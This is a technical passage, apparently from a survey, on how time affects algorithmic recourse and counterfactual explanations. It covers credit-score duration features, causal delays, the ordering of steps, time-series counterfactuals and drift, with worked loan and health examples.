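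Simpler methods can hide the problem. When Kothari and colleagues gave Ustun and colleagues' method only basic constraints, such as fixed features and whole numbers, it returned an action for 99.9% of the people the logistic regression refused. For 95.5% of them, the action broke at least one constraint in the full set.

### Duration features in credit scores

Many of the features used in a credit decision can depend on time. Of the 43 features that Kothari and colleagues use from the HELOC data, nine measure durations. They cover the length of the account history, the average age of the accounts, how recently the person opened one, and whether the last missed payment was within one, three or five years. Six more record permanent facts, such as whether the person has ever been 90 days late on a payment.

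The constraints allow a missed payment to become older, and the account history lengthens as it does. Moving the last missed payment past the five-year mark adds five years to the history. The constraints don't limit the total time, so the "available action" for someone who missed a payment last month may be to wait five years.

The constraints also leave out some changes that come simply from waiting. The length of the account history can change only through the features about missed payments, so a customer who has never missed a payment can't gain any, although in reality every customer gains a year each year. Kothari and colleagues also hold fixed an external estimate of the person's risk, which would probably improve along with the rest of the record. They meant to include only indisputable limits, but these two are disputable over a period of years. Some of the 22% to 31% might well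 get approval by waiting, while some of the others can get it only through an action that takes far too long. The percentages are therefore better evidence about the models than about any applicant's prospects. Kothari and colleagues recommend such tests for flagging harmful models, not for certifying safe ones.

SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, holds data on about 68 million people, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by vzbv, the national federation of consumer organisations. BBVA's *The new SCHUFA score* gives 17 March 2026 as the start of a new calculation. The revised score awards points on twelve criteria instead of about 100, and consumers are supposed to be able to follow the calculation. Biallo (2026), a German guide to personal finance, reports SCHUFA's statement that age, origin, gender and name are not among the criteria. A person therefore gains no points just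 by growing older, but missed payments and loans cancelled by the bank do affect the points.

Hesse (2026) reports in *Neuer Schufa-Score* that the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung found that SCHUFA has other scoring models alongside its new published score, including one for mortgages. A person might therefore wait for the published score to rise and then apply to a lender that uses a different one.

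### Limits that differ from person to person

Constraints that apply to everybody leave out most of what stops a particular person from acting. Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, distinguish between features that a given person can't change and features that they find harder to change than others. They tested the effect of the first kind on simulated loan applicants who could in principle change their income, savings, loan amount and loan length. For each applicant, they randomly chose which of these four features could be changed.

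An exact search that accepted only realistic profiles found a way for 95.9% of applicants to be approved when they could change all four features. This fell to 79.6% with three features, 53.9% with two and 22% with one. A faster method based on neural networks succeeded for 83.6% with one feature, but only about a quarter of the profiles it recommended were at least as likely, judging by the data, as the applicant's original profile.

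A deadline also reduces the number of features a person can change. Within a week, an applicant can change the amount and length of the loan but can rarely do much about income or savings. The percentages do not apply directly to deadlines, because Budde and colleagues removed features at random, whereas a short deadline always removes the ones that take longest to change. Still, they suggest that many people who have recourse in theory would lose it if they had to act soon.

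Budde and colleagues propose asking applicants about their limits before the search begins. Applicants could sort the features into those they can and can't change, rank them by difficulty, or rate each one. None of these questionnaires includes a question about when the person needs the loan. It would be easy to add one, and the answer would give the lender a value for T. Budde and colleagues also found that ignoring personal limits can hide differences between social groups in how demanding and how realistic the recommended actions are. They quote Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Mark Alfano's worry that the people who need recourse most often may have the least time, energy and money to pursue it.

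When no action leads to the desired prediction, it helps to know which limit is responsible. Cheon, Stewart and colleagues draw reachable points at random and estimate the share that gets the desired prediction, a method that can handle continuous features and chance effects. To conclude with 95% confidence that this share is below 1%, they need at least 299 draws without a single success, since log 0.05 / log 0.99 ≈ 298.07.

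They applied this to records of 29,400 defendants in New York State, with a model that predicted rearrest within three years of release. Even when they allowed prior arrests to fall to zero, 17.3% of the people predicted to reoffend had fixed predictions. Relaxing one constraint at a time, they found that the main causes were the person's age at release and a feature recording drug abuse. Age at release cannot change once the person is out, even though they get older every year.

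A lender could relax a deadline in the same way, by lengthening T one month at a time until an approved point appears. For the applicant who missed a payment four months ago, the first one appears at month 20.

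## How long a change takes to work, and in what order to act

After a person changes one feature, the effects on other features may take years to appear. In the savings example of Karimi and colleagues, a salary rise of 10,000 also added 3,000 to the account balance. Together, these brought salary plus five times the balance to the required 225,000. Suppose 1,000 of the extra savings arrives after one year and the other 2,000 after two years.

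| Time since the rise | Salary | Balance | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85,000 | 25,000 | 210,000 | Refusal |
| 1 year | 85,000 | 26,000 | 215,000 | Refusal |
| 2 years | 85,000 | 28,000 | 225,000 | Approval |

The causal model in the original example has only the last row. If the applicant got the rise and reapplied the same month, the bank would refuse again, even though the model was right about how much people save.

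### Why early causes look attractive

Leaving out delays can also change which action a method recommends. Beretta and Cinquini illustrate this with a chain in which a college education improves a person's skill, and skill raises salary:

skill = a × education + noise

salary = b × skill + noise

Someone who wants a higher salary can go to college or take a training course that improves the relevant skill directly. Suppose a unit of college raises skill by a = 3, a unit of training raises it by 1, and each unit of skill raises salary by b = 2. To raise salary by 6, the person needs one unit of college or three units of training. If a unit of either takes the same effort, a method that minimises effort recommends college, whether the degree takes four months or four years, because the equations contain no durations.

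Features near the start of a causal chain often have this advantage, because changing them affects everything downstream, and the effect can grow along the way. Beretta and Cinquini describe this as a possible bias towards root nodes, the variables at the start of a causal graph. This is a problem for advice because some of these features, such as education, are slow to change.

Their remedy is to add time to the cost of an action:

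cost = effort + λ × time

The weight λ is the amount of effort considered equal to a year of waiting. If college takes 4.5 years to raise the person's pay and the course takes half a year, the total of effort and weighted waiting time is 1 + 4.5λ for college and 3 + 0.5λ for the course. The course has the lower total when λ is above 0.5.

### Measuring the delay

A change can affect the outcome through several causal paths, some slower than others. Beretta and Cinquini's first formula uses the path with the longest total delay, because the full effect is visible only when the slowest process has finished. Their second formula is an average over all the paths, weighted by causal effect:

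time = Σ (w × t) / Σ w

Here t is the total delay along a path and w is the path's effect, which is the product of the coefficients along it.

In the equations they use for a simulated lender, one unit of education raises income by 4 directly. It also raises the person's job level by 4, and each unit of job level raises income by 5, which adds 4 × 5 = 20. Suppose the direct effect takes 2 years and the effect through the job takes 4.5 (both delays are invented). The longest path gives 4.5 years, and the average is

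(4 × 2 + 20 × 4.5) / (4 + 20) = 98 / 24 ≈ 4.1 years

The average is less sensitive to minor paths. If education also raised income by 0.1 through a 10-year route, the longest path would increase to 10 years, while the average would stay at about 4.1.

In this example, the average does not fit Beretta and Cinquini's interpretation of it as roughly the time when a significant portion of the effect becomes observable. After 4.1 years, only the direct effect has arrived, which is 4 of 24 units, or 17%. The rest comes five months later. The formula also goes wrong when paths work in opposite directions. If the direct effect were −4, perhaps because graduates start on lower pay, the result would be (−8 + 90) / 16 ≈ 5.1 years, which is longer than either path takes. Weighting each path by the absolute size of its effect would prevent this. Even then, the average is more useful for ranking actions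 than for telling someone when to reapply.

To choose a date, the applicant needs to know the effect at each moment. *A Practical Approach to Causal Inference over Time* (Cinquini, Beretta and colleagues, 2024) defines this effect as the expected difference at time t between the process with the intervention and the process without it, given everything that happened before. In the education example, the effect on income is zero for the first two years, 4 from then until four and a half years, and 24 after that.

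They also prove that a static causal model can describe the long-run equilibrium of a stable linear process. Each static coefficient is the sum of the coefficients for the separate delays. In the savings example, 0.1 of salary after one year and 0.2 after two add up to the 0.3 in the static equation. A static model can therefore correctly predict where a person ends up, but not when they get there. Recovering the delays requires repeated records of the same variables, which a lender may not have. The proof does not cover the trends that De Toni and colleagues study.

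### When a deadline should be a constraint

Adding time to the cost makes sense if waiting is a burden but late approval is still worth having. If approval is worthless after a certain date, the date should be a constraint. Suppose the person choosing between college and the course needs the higher salary within a year, and λ is 0.3. The cost is 1 + 1.35 = 2.35 for college and 3 + 0.15 = 3.15 for the course, so the method recommends college, which would raise the salary three and a half years too late. A one-year constraint would rule out college whatever the value of λ. Raising λ to 0.6 would also fix this case, but with any fixed λ, a large enough saving in effort can outweigh a missed deadline.

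The choice between the two formulas can then determine whether a change meets a deadline. If the deadline is 4.2 years, education meets it under the average formula, which gives 4.1 years, although most of the effect arrives too late. Under the longest-path formula, education misses the deadline, which is correct for someone who needs the full 24 units of income. Someone who needs only 4 units will have them after two years, so both formulas overstate that person's wait.

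### Testing the bias

Beretta and Cinquini used a simulation to look for the bias. They generated 10,000 people from equations loosely based on the German Credit data, shifted one feature at a time by an amount with the same cost for each, and measured how much the outcome changed per unit of cost. Education changed it by 0.181, income by 0.137, job by 0.087 and savings by 0.066. Age and gender had larger effects, but the simulated applicants could not choose to change them. A causal method that does not account for delays would therefore recommend more education over a pay rise.

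This shows that the bias can occur, but the result depends heavily on what counts as equal effort. Beretta and Cinquini measured each shift in units of the feature's own noise, the variation that its causes do not explain. They rejected the usual unit, the feature's total spread in the population, because features late in the chain inherit the variation of everything before them, which makes changing them look easy.

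With changes measured in standard deviations, the usual unit, the same equations give the opposite recommendation. The standard deviation of education in the simulated population is about 11, so raising education by one standard deviation raises income by 24 × 11, or roughly 270. Raising income directly by one standard deviation counts as equally difficult and adds about 390. Education affects the outcome only through income, so the method would now recommend the pay rise.

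Beretta and Cinquini did not use either time formula in the experiment, so it is not evidence that the new cost helps anyone. In the doctoral thesis *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, Beretta (2026) restates the argument and adds that advice that ignores time could worsen inequalities for disadvantaged groups. This is plausible, since people with little money can least afford years of study before seeing any benefit, but the supporting data are again partly simulated.

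### Putting the steps in order

When advice involves several changes, the person also has to decide what to do first. A counterfactual point doesn't show the order, because it contains only the final values. It also leaves out temporary changes. Naumann and Ntoutsi (2021), in *Consequence-aware Sequential Counterfactual Generation*, describe someone who cuts their working hours to get a degree and increases them again afterwards. Their hours are the same at the start and the end, so the counterfactual point doesn't show the cut, although the person may not be able to finish the degree without it.

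Naumann and Ntoutsi multiply the effort of each step by a discount between 0 and 1, which depends on what the person has already done. In their example, someone outside the United States wants to get a bachelor's degree, move to the United States and become a developer. The degree costs half as much before the move. Having the degree and living in the United States each make the job easier to get, and the discount for the job is 1 with neither, 0.75 with one and 0.5 with both. They report totals of 27.5 and 22.5 for two of the possible orders. Efforts of 5 for the degree, 15 for the move and 10 for the job reproduce those totals:

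| Order | First step | Second step | Third step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree, move, job | 2.5 | 15 | 5 | 22.5 |
| Move, job, degree | 15 | 7.5 | 5 | 27.5 |
| Job, move, degree | 10 | 15 | 5 | 30 |

All three orders lead to the same final state, but the last takes a third more effort than the first. Naumann and Ntoutsi allow effort to be measured in years, in which case the total effort is also the time the plan takes, provided the steps do not overlap.

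The researchers tested the method on 100 people from census data whom a model had put in the lower income class. Education was the most common first step, and it never came after a step that increased capital gains. This follows from the discounts, which they wrote by hand and which made capital gains easier to increase for people with more education. Without a deadline, such discounts can favour features that are slow to change, much as a causal model without delays can.

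Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues (2020), in *Ordered Counterfactual Explanation by Mixed-Integer Linear Optimization*, choose the changes and their order together. They add an ordering cost to the usual distance, and calculate it from the work that remains at each step after the effects of earlier steps:

remaining work = target change − effects of earlier steps

In one example, one more unit of job skill raises income by 6, and the advice is to increase skill by 1 and income by 6. If the person improves the skill first, no work on income remains. If they start with income, they have to do 6 units of work on it and then 1 on skill. So advice that lists both changes can be easier to follow than advice that lists only the higher income. But the calculation assumes that the higher income has arrived by the time the second step begins.

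A second example shows a weakness in the method. The targets are one more hour of work per day, 4 more units of income and 3 more of health. The extra hour raises income by 4 and lowers health by 0.5. If the person works more first, they must then improve their health by 3.5 units to reach the target. If they improve their health first, the formula requires only 3 units, so Kanamori and colleagues consider this order more reasonable. The formula assumes that later steps do not affect features the person has already changed. But the extra hour would presumably still lower health by 0.5, leaving a net gain of 2.5 and possibly putting the person on the wrong side of the decision boundary. When effects add up, the person needs 3.5 units in either order. Order matters when an earlier step makes a later one easier or quicker, as in Naumann and Ntoutsi's example.

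Kanamori and colleagues remove the order between steps that do not affect each other, so that a person can work on them at the same time. In their example, education has to come before job skill, but working hours can change alongside either. If education took 36 months, job skill 6 and working hours 3, the plan would take 45 months one step at a time and 42 with the overlap. The 42 months are the length of the longest path through the plan, as in Beretta and Cinquini's first formula.

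### Plans with uncertain steps

Methods that produce a fixed sequence of actions assume that the result of each action is known. *Amortized Generation of Sequential Algorithmic Recourses for Black-box Models* (Verma, Hines and Dickerson, 2021) instead treats recourse as a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions under uncertainty. It consists of the states a person can be in, the actions available, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each action. A learning algorithm then finds a policy, which gives the next action for every state.

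One example is a 25-year-old cleaner with a high-school education who earns 20,000 and has been refused a loan. The cleaner might study full time with no income or work part time for 5,000, finish a degree at 28 or 29, and then earn 60,000 as a clerk or 80,000 in a technical job. Income would stay below 20,000 for several years, so reapplying halfway through would probably go worse than the first application.

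Verma and colleagues multiply future rewards by 0.99 for every step, which favours plans with few steps, regardless of how long each step takes. Their reward for reaching approval is 100. If a three-year degree counts as one step, the discounted reward is 99, whereas multiplying by 0.99 for every month would reduce it to about 70.

On three datasets, the method found a route to approval for 97.3% to 100% of people. The routes changed only 1.0 to 1.2 features on average, so there was usually little to put in order, and the results provide little evidence about the benefits of ordering. There is some evidence that people like advice in steps. Verma and colleagues cite a study by Singh and others in which 54 participants considered 15 scenarios each and on the whole preferred stepwise advice to a single overall change. The study measured preference, not whether people succeed in following the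 steps.

Verma and colleagues minimise only the expected cost, whereas a later method, *SafeAR* (2023), also takes risk into account. Suppose one plan always takes 24 months, while another has an 80% chance of taking 12 months and a 20% chance of taking 72. Both take 24 months on average, but someone who needs a loan within three years has a 20% chance of missing the deadline with the second plan.

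### When people follow the advice imperfectly

People rarely carry out a long plan exactly. *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2024) models an error at every step, with a variance proportional to the size of the change. Suppose a bank approves scores of 80 or more, and each step of a plan adds an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. After four steps, the total error has a standard deviation of 2. An applicant who aims for exactly 80 will fail half the time, and needs to aim for about 83.3 to have a 95% chance of approval. With a one-step plan, aiming for about 81.6 is enough.

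Xuan and colleagues trained a method to find sequences that tolerate such errors and compared it with others in simulations. On census data, its sequences failed in 4% of attempts, compared with 51% for the method of Verma and colleagues, but required more than twice as much total change. On German Credit, the new method failed in 23% of attempts and Verma's in 51%, but the new method found a sequence for only 71% of refused people, compared with 93% for Verma's. Multiplying the share of people for whom each method found a sequence by the share of attempts that succeeded suggests that about 55% of all refused people would get approval with the new method and 46% with Verma's.

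By the same calculation, Mothilal and colleagues' 2019 method would get 68% of people approved, although it was not designed for sequences or errors. People would have to change almost eight features instead of two, and the total change would be about twice as large as with Xuan and colleagues' method. The simulation cannot show whether people would accept that much extra work for a better chance of approval. The simulated errors also depend on the size of a change but not on how long it takes, so waiting a year adds no uncertainty.

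Someone who completes only part of a step may need new advice. *Explanations-Driven Active Feature Acquisition for Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) uses the term "iterative partial fulfillment" for this. If the applicant in the loan example aims for 60,000 but gets a rise to only 54,000 after three months, the score is 54 + 22.5 = 76.5. The original advice would have them seek another 6,000, but they can now reach 80 by staying in the job for a little over four more months. A policy helps here because it gives a next step from whatever point the person has reached.

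Others give up. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues, 2025) simulates people who are more likely to drop out after repeated failures or when the advice requires large changes. Those who continue may fail to make some of the changes, and the probability of failing at a change depends on its size and how hard the feature is to alter. They may also wait several rounds before reapplying.

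Ceccon and colleagues measure separately how many people carry out the advice and how many of those get approval. If 100 rejected applicants receive a plan, 20 complete it and reapply in time, and the bank approves 18 of them, the plan's validity is 90%, but it has helped only 18 of the 100.

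## When the input is itself a record over time

In the loan example, the bank's model uses two numbers that describe the applicant on a single day. Other models use a time series, which is a list of measurements in time order, such as a heart trace or a year of bank balances. The input then covers a period that ends by the time of the decision. This period is separate from the time lag τ between one decision and the next. A trace of one heartbeat covers about a second, but the patient's next check-up may be a year away. With bank balances, the months after a refusal become part of the record that the lender examines next time.

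Suppose a lender averages an applicant's month-end balances over the past twelve months and approves the loan if the average is at least 2,000. Someone applies at the end of December with the balances below, which dropped in March because of a car repair.

| Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep | Oct | Nov | Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 2,200 | 200 | 600 | 1,000 | 1,400 | 1,600 | 1,800 | 1,900 | 2,000 | 2,100 | 2,200 |

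The balances total 19,400, an average of about 1,617, and the lender refuses. The applicant needed a total of 24,000 and fell 4,600 short.

### How methods alter a series

Schlegel and Seidl (2026), in *What-If Explanations Over Time*, survey counterfactual methods for time-series classifiers and sort them into six families.

| Family | How it alters the series | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation-based | Adjusts individual values while keeping the distance small | Spreads tiny changes over many moments |
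| Evolutionary | Mutates and recombines many candidates and keeps the best | Can take minutes or hours per case |
| Instance-based | Borrows from a real case of the other class | Needs a suitable case to borrow from |
| Latent-space | Alters a compressed version of the series and expands it again | The change in the compressed version is hard to interpret |
| Segment-based | Replaces a characteristic stretch | Can miss decisions that depend on a gradual trend |
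| Hybrid | Combines several of these techniques | Sensitive to design choices |

*Instance-based Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Classification* (Delaney, Greene and Keane, 2020) presents Native Guide, an early instance-based method. Native Guide first searches the training data for the nearest neighbour, in the other class, of the series being explained. It then finds the stretch that most influences the classifier's decision and copies the neighbour's values for that stretch into the series being explained. If the class does not change, it lengthens the stretch and tries again. In the worst case, it returns the entire neighbour.

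Suppose the most similar approved customer had a balance of 1,950 in every month from March to June. Copying the March balance raises the applicant's total to 21,150. Copying April as well raises it to 22,500, adding May raises it to 23,450, and adding June raises it to 24,000. So the lender would have approved the loan if the balance had been 1,950 from March to June. But the altered balance then falls to 1,600 in July for no reason. *Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning* (Li, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues, 2026) points out that a borrowed segment may fit badly with the rest of the series.

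Gradient search calculates how a tiny change in each value would affect the model's output, moves the values slightly towards the desired class, and repeats until the class changes. It can minimise the same kind of sum as Wachter and colleagues' original method, with one feature for each moment. Every month counts equally in the lender's average, so the nearest approved record by straight-line distance has about 383 more in each of the twelve months. Schlegel and Seidl found that unconstrained optimisation can alter more than 70% of the points in a series, while evolutionary methods alter as little as 10%. Glacier, a more recent gradient method, reduces this problem with a constraint vector, which *GALACTIC* (2026) describes as discouraging changes in chosen regions of the series.

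Generative methods learn what realistic series look like and produce a new one. Li and colleagues use an autoencoder, in which one network compresses a series into a short code and another rebuilds the series from that code. A third network learns to alter the code. During training, it earns a reward of 1 when the rebuilt series falls in the desired class and a penalty for moving far from the original. After training, the method produces each counterfactual in one step, without a new search. For the loan applicant, it might return a whole year with a shallower dip. *Shapelet-based Model-agnostic Counterfactual Local Explanations for Time Series Classification* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) combines a generative network with shapelets, short stretches of a series that help to tell the classes apart.

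### Nobody can change last March

These explanations may all be true, but the applicant cannot act on any of them, because they require different balances in months that are over. The gap between explanation and recommendation is wider here than for a snapshot, because some features of a snapshot can still change, while every value in a record of the past is fixed. If a constraint vector ruled out changes to all past months, the search would have nothing left to alter.

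Schlegel and Seidl include past events among the things a recommendation must not change, and note that current methods rarely take account of what a particular user can do. Even methods designed with action in mind often edit the past. In *No Dtrain*, Sun, Aoki and Wilson (2025) make each change last from a chosen moment to the end of the record, which is more realistic than a one-month jump, but that moment still lies in the past. In one of their examples, a simple rule gives Albania an unfavourable label because its GDP per person and health spending were below average over the last five years, and the counterfactual raises both for those years. Users can rule out changes to a whole feature, such as GDP, but a government that can increase health spending from next year needs to rule out only the changes before then.

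*ConTex* (Voets, Tercan and colleagues, 2026) describes its method for forecasting models as forward-looking. The method finds a small change to the input that brings the forecast into a desired range. In tests on tourism data, the models used 72 months of figures to forecast the next 24. Although the desired outcome was in the future, the method altered past figures, those within the 72 months. On smooth data, it mostly altered the latest ones.

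*Algorithmic Recourse in Abnormal Multivariate Time Series* (2023) comes closer to usable advice. When a detector labels the current moment abnormal, the method leaves earlier readings unchanged and looks for an action at that moment that would return later readings to normal.

### Planning the months that the lender will see next

The loan applicant can also leave the past alone and plan ahead. Each month that passes adds a new balance to the lender's record and removes the oldest one. If the applicant waits n months and has the same balance b at the end of each, the lender approves when

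n × b + (old balances still in the record) ≥ 24,000

| New months | Total of old balances still in the record | Balance needed in each new month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17,000 | 7,000 |
| 2 | 14,800 | 4,600 |
| 3 | 14,600 | 3,133 |
| 4 | 14,000 | 2,500 |
| 5 | 13,000 | 2,200 |
| 6 | 11,600 | 2,067 |

The applicant already has 2,200 and can qualify at the end of May by keeping the balance there, because the low balances of the previous March, April and May will have dropped out of the record by then. The average first falls slightly, to 1,600 at the end of January, because the first balance to drop out is the 2,400 from a year earlier. Saving an extra 120 a month would bring approval forward to the end of April, with balances of 2,320, 2,440, 2,560 and 2,680.

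The plan works only if the applicant avoids another large bill and the lender keeps its rule. Forecasting a person's balances is a problem in itself. With a neural network, the calculation would also be more complicated, because the same dip might count differently as it moves towards the start of the record. For each possible date, one would have to construct the full twelve-month record the lender would see and run the model on it.

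### Changes that carry forward

A realistic plan also has to allow for the effect of one month on the next. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Should be Human-Centered and Temporally Coherent*, Chukwu, Schouten and colleagues (2025) argue that most methods neglect this. Their example is an app for people with type 2 diabetes, which might suggest eating less carbohydrate at a certain time. This affects the person's glucose afterwards, so the person cannot choose each later level separately. They propose changing the series at one moment, modelling the effect on the rest of the series, and only then running the classifier. De Toni and colleagues note that some methods for series with several variables ignore causal links altogether.

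If the car repair in March had cost 460 less and the applicant had left the money in the account, all ten balances from March to December would have been 460 higher, and that would have been enough. A method that changes only the March balance has to add 4,600 to it.

The right method also depends on who will use the result. Chukwu and colleagues point out that people can change how much they walk but not their ECG, the electrical trace of the heart. An explanation that shows an altered ECG may help a doctor or a developer, but a patient needs one that shows what they can do.

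They also tested how well counterfactuals from existing methods withstand noise, which could come from measurement or from people following advice inexactly. They compared Native Guide with AB-CF, which replaces the most informative segments; TSEvo, an evolutionary method; and CoMTE, which replaces whole channels (complete signals, such as the output of one sensor). They trained a neural network classifier for each of four datasets, three of heart traces and one on epilepsy, and randomly chose 100 cases from each. They then added random noise to every point of the original series and of the counterfactuals, and checked whether the predicted class stayed the same. The noise ranged from 0 to 1.2 times the series' standard deviation.

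On ECG200, a set of heart traces with 96 measurements each, fewer than 40% of the counterfactuals from Native Guide and TSEvo kept the desired class at a noise level of 0.4, while over 65% of the corresponding original traces kept their class even at 1.2. AB-CF's counterfactuals also failed quickly as noise increased, and CoMTE's failed more gradually. These figures exclude cases where a method had not produced a working counterfactual even without noise, which were 40 of 100 with AB-CF, 28 with Native Guide and 10 with each of the others.

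CoMTE probably did better because ECG200 has only one channel. Replacing that channel replaces the entire trace with one from another case, and nearly every point changed in the results. The new trace may lie well inside the desired class, but it reveals little about what mattered in the original.

Some of the gap between originals and counterfactuals is expected, because a search for the smallest sufficient change ends near the decision boundary. The experiment also added noise independently at each point, whereas real lapses tend to last. Someone who stops exercising in March will probably still be inactive in April. The experiment shows that these counterfactuals are fragile targets, but its failure rates do not measure the chance that a person who follows advice will fail.

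### Sequences of decisions

Some records contain decisions as well as measurements. For example, a therapist chooses a theme for a session, the patient's condition changes, and the therapist chooses again. In *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021) look for the best outcome that could have resulted from changing at most k of the decisions. They model the treatment as a Markov decision process with a noise term for chance at each step. They keep the noise the same when they change a decision, so the patient has the same good or bad luck in the alternative history.

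Their algorithm works backwards from the last session. Let h(s, r, c) be the best expected total reward for a patient in state s with r sessions left and c changes still allowed. It is the larger of these two values:

keep the decision: R(s, a) + E[h(s′, r − 1, c)]

change it: max over a′ ≠ a of ( R(s, a′) + E[h(s′, r − 1, c − 1)] )

Here a is the therapist's actual decision, R is the reward for the session, which is higher when symptoms are milder, s′ is the patient's next state, and E averages over the possible next states.

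Tsirtsis and colleagues applied this to 73 people with mild to moderate depression, who had each attended 10 to 20 weekly sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy. With up to three changes, the estimated improvement was small for most patients and exceeded 3% for only a fifth. For one patient it was 9.5%, and the suggested changes were concentrated in three sessions, starting when the patient had begun to get worse after a partial recovery. The algorithm often replaced cognitive restructuring, which works on patterns of thought, with behavioural activation, which encourages people to do more. A researcher from the original clinical trial considered this sensible because restructuring is very difficult when symptoms are severe.

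One expert's view of one patient is weak support, and Tsirtsis and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend crucially on their causal model. They use the method to pick out patients and sessions for closer inspection. The method keeps each patient's luck fixed, which suits a review of past sessions but not a plan for future ones.

In that study, the patient's condition could take only five values. In *Finding Counterfactually Optimal Action Sequences in Continuous State Spaces*, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2023) extended the approach to conditions measured on a continuous scale. They showed that no fast method is likely to solve every such problem, and developed a search that is guaranteed to find the best sequence of actions if small differences in the patient's condition have limited effects later.

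### Diagnosis and debugging

People who review a decision can learn from an altered past without acting on it. Delaney and colleagues imagine a cardiologist who sees a patient's normal heartbeat next to an altered one that the classifier labels a heart attack. The difference shows which part of the trace the classifier relies on. The same technique works on the light spectra used to identify foods. If a small part of the spectrum is enough to tell Arabica from Robusta coffee beans, a cheaper sensor could measure only that part. In Schlegel and Seidl's example, Native Guide replaces a single oscillation in the signal from a car sensor. An engineer could check whether that oscillation corresponds to a known fault.

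A counterfactual that changes past months' values can help the loan applicant if the record is wrong. Suppose the lender overlooked a second account that held 1,150 at the end of each month from March to June. Including it adds the missing 4,600, and the applicant qualifies without waiting. Because the explanation concerns March to June, the applicant knows to check those months' statements first.

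Developers can edit the record of past events to find out what a prediction depends on. In *From Explanations to Interventions*, Yu and Ha (2026) delete, insert or re-time past events until a model that predicts the next event chooses a specified alternative. In one case from an online course, deleting a single past interaction moved the model's fifth choice to first place. That interaction had supported the original prediction and counted against the alternative. A developer can then consider whether one interaction should have so much influence.

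Yu and Ha also used their method to find six changes to medical treatment that each switched a model's prediction from death to survival. They then ran each change in a patient simulator, and the simulated patient survived in five of the six runs.

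## When the person's circumstances and the economy drift

The loan applicant who plans to qualify at the end of May by keeping 2,200 in the account is relying on a forecast of their own finances. A large bill in April, or a slow rise in living costs that drained the account, would ruin the plan even if the lender kept its rule. Such a plan can also fail when a model uses data from a single day, because the person's features will have changed by the time they apply again.

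Drift can also help the applicant. If pay in the original loan example rises by 3% a year in line with prices, an income of 52,000 becomes about 55,200 after two years. This raises the score by three points, although the applicant can buy no more than before.

De Toni and colleagues (2025) give the main formal analysis of drift. They keep the classifier fixed and let people's features change over time. This makes sense if the relation between people's data and the outcome, such as repayment, stays the same, because the bank then has no reason to retrain its model.

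### Advice for a later date

In their framework, each feature follows a causal equation that runs through time:

Xᵢ(t) = fᵢ(causes at step t and at earlier steps) + Uᵢ(t)

The function fᵢ can change over time, which allows for trends. The noise terms Uᵢ(t) are independent of each other and across time steps, and their distribution never changes.

Suppose a bank refuses Alice a loan at time t and recommends a degree. She enrols immediately and graduates τ steps later. De Toni and colleagues represent all of this as a single push θ, which shifts some of her features at time t + τ and takes full effect at that moment. They then look for the cheapest push that satisfies

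E[h(X(t + τ) after the push)] ≥ 1/2

The model's output h lies between 0 and 1, the bank approves at 1/2 or above, and E averages over the possible futures. The requirement is weak because advice that only just meets it may fail in about half of those futures.

### Advice for one person or for people like them

Karimi and colleagues use a savings example to show the difference between individual and subgroup recourse. Individual recourse uses the applicant's own noise term of 2,500 and recommends a salary of 85,000, which brings salary plus five times the balance to the required 225,000.

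Subgroup recourse recommends an action that works on average for everyone who shares the applicant's values for the features that a pay rise does not affect, such as age. It does not use the applicant's own noise term. If the noise averages zero in this group, a salary s gives an average total of s + 5 × 0.3s = 2.5s, so the recommended salary is 90,000. The individual recommendation is lower because this applicant saves more than average.

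For a later date, however, the bank cannot complete the individual calculation, because it works out the 2,500 from the recorded balance and next year's balance is not on record yet. De Toni and colleagues prove that one can recover a person's future counterfactual exactly if and only if the noise has no variance and a constant mean. Carrying this year's noise forward, as Bynum and colleagues do, is exact only if the noise never varies.

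How much this matters depends on how much of the noise lasts. If it is independent from year to year, as De Toni and colleagues assume, the applicant's 2,500 does not help predict next year's noise, and the best estimate of the salary needed is the subgroup's 90,000. If half of the variation lasts, next year's estimated noise is 1,250 and the salary needed is 87,500. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) takes this middle position, allowing the hidden factors before and after a person acts to share information without being identical. Records of the same person's outcomes at both times could show how much carries over.

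The proof implies that individual advice about the future cannot be optimal if there is any noise, but it can still be good. Suppose the noise in next year's balance is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 2,000. A salary of 90,000 then gives the applicant a 50% chance of approval, and about 96,600 gives a 95% chance. In most cases a salary below 96,600 would have been enough, but nobody can know in advance how far below.

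De Toni and colleagues also tested the effect of noise in a simulation that had no trend and gave the method the true causal equations. The more noise they added, the less often individual advice worked 50 steps later, even though the advice included a safety margin.

### When the world is stationary

Subgroup advice does better. De Toni and colleagues prove that if the process is stationary and the classifier stays the same, the best subgroup advice for today is also the best for any later date, because it depends on the subgroup's average, which doesn't change over time. In the savings example, a salary of 90,000 would be the right target in one year or in ten.

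The proof uses a linear score, for which only averages matter. Its definition of a stationary process keeps the averages and covariances constant but lets other aspects of the distribution change, and those could matter too with a neural network.

Most economic quantities have trends, however. In a small example from De Toni and colleagues, a single feature X, which could be an index of someone's finances, follows the equation

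X(t) = αX(t − 1) − ct + noise

The bank approves if X is at least zero. The number α is the share of the previous value that carries over, and c is the strength of a downward trend. If the noise averages zero, the push that the person needs is the expected shortfall, which follows the rule

push(t) = α × push(t − 1) + ct

Let α be 0.5 and c be 0.1. A person who starts at 0 needs a push of 0.10 at step 1. At step 2, half of that 0.10 remains and the trend adds 0.2, so the person needs a push of 0.25. The table compares this person with someone who starts at −1.

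| Step | Push needed from a start of 0 | Push needed from a start of −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.425 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.6125 | 0.675 |

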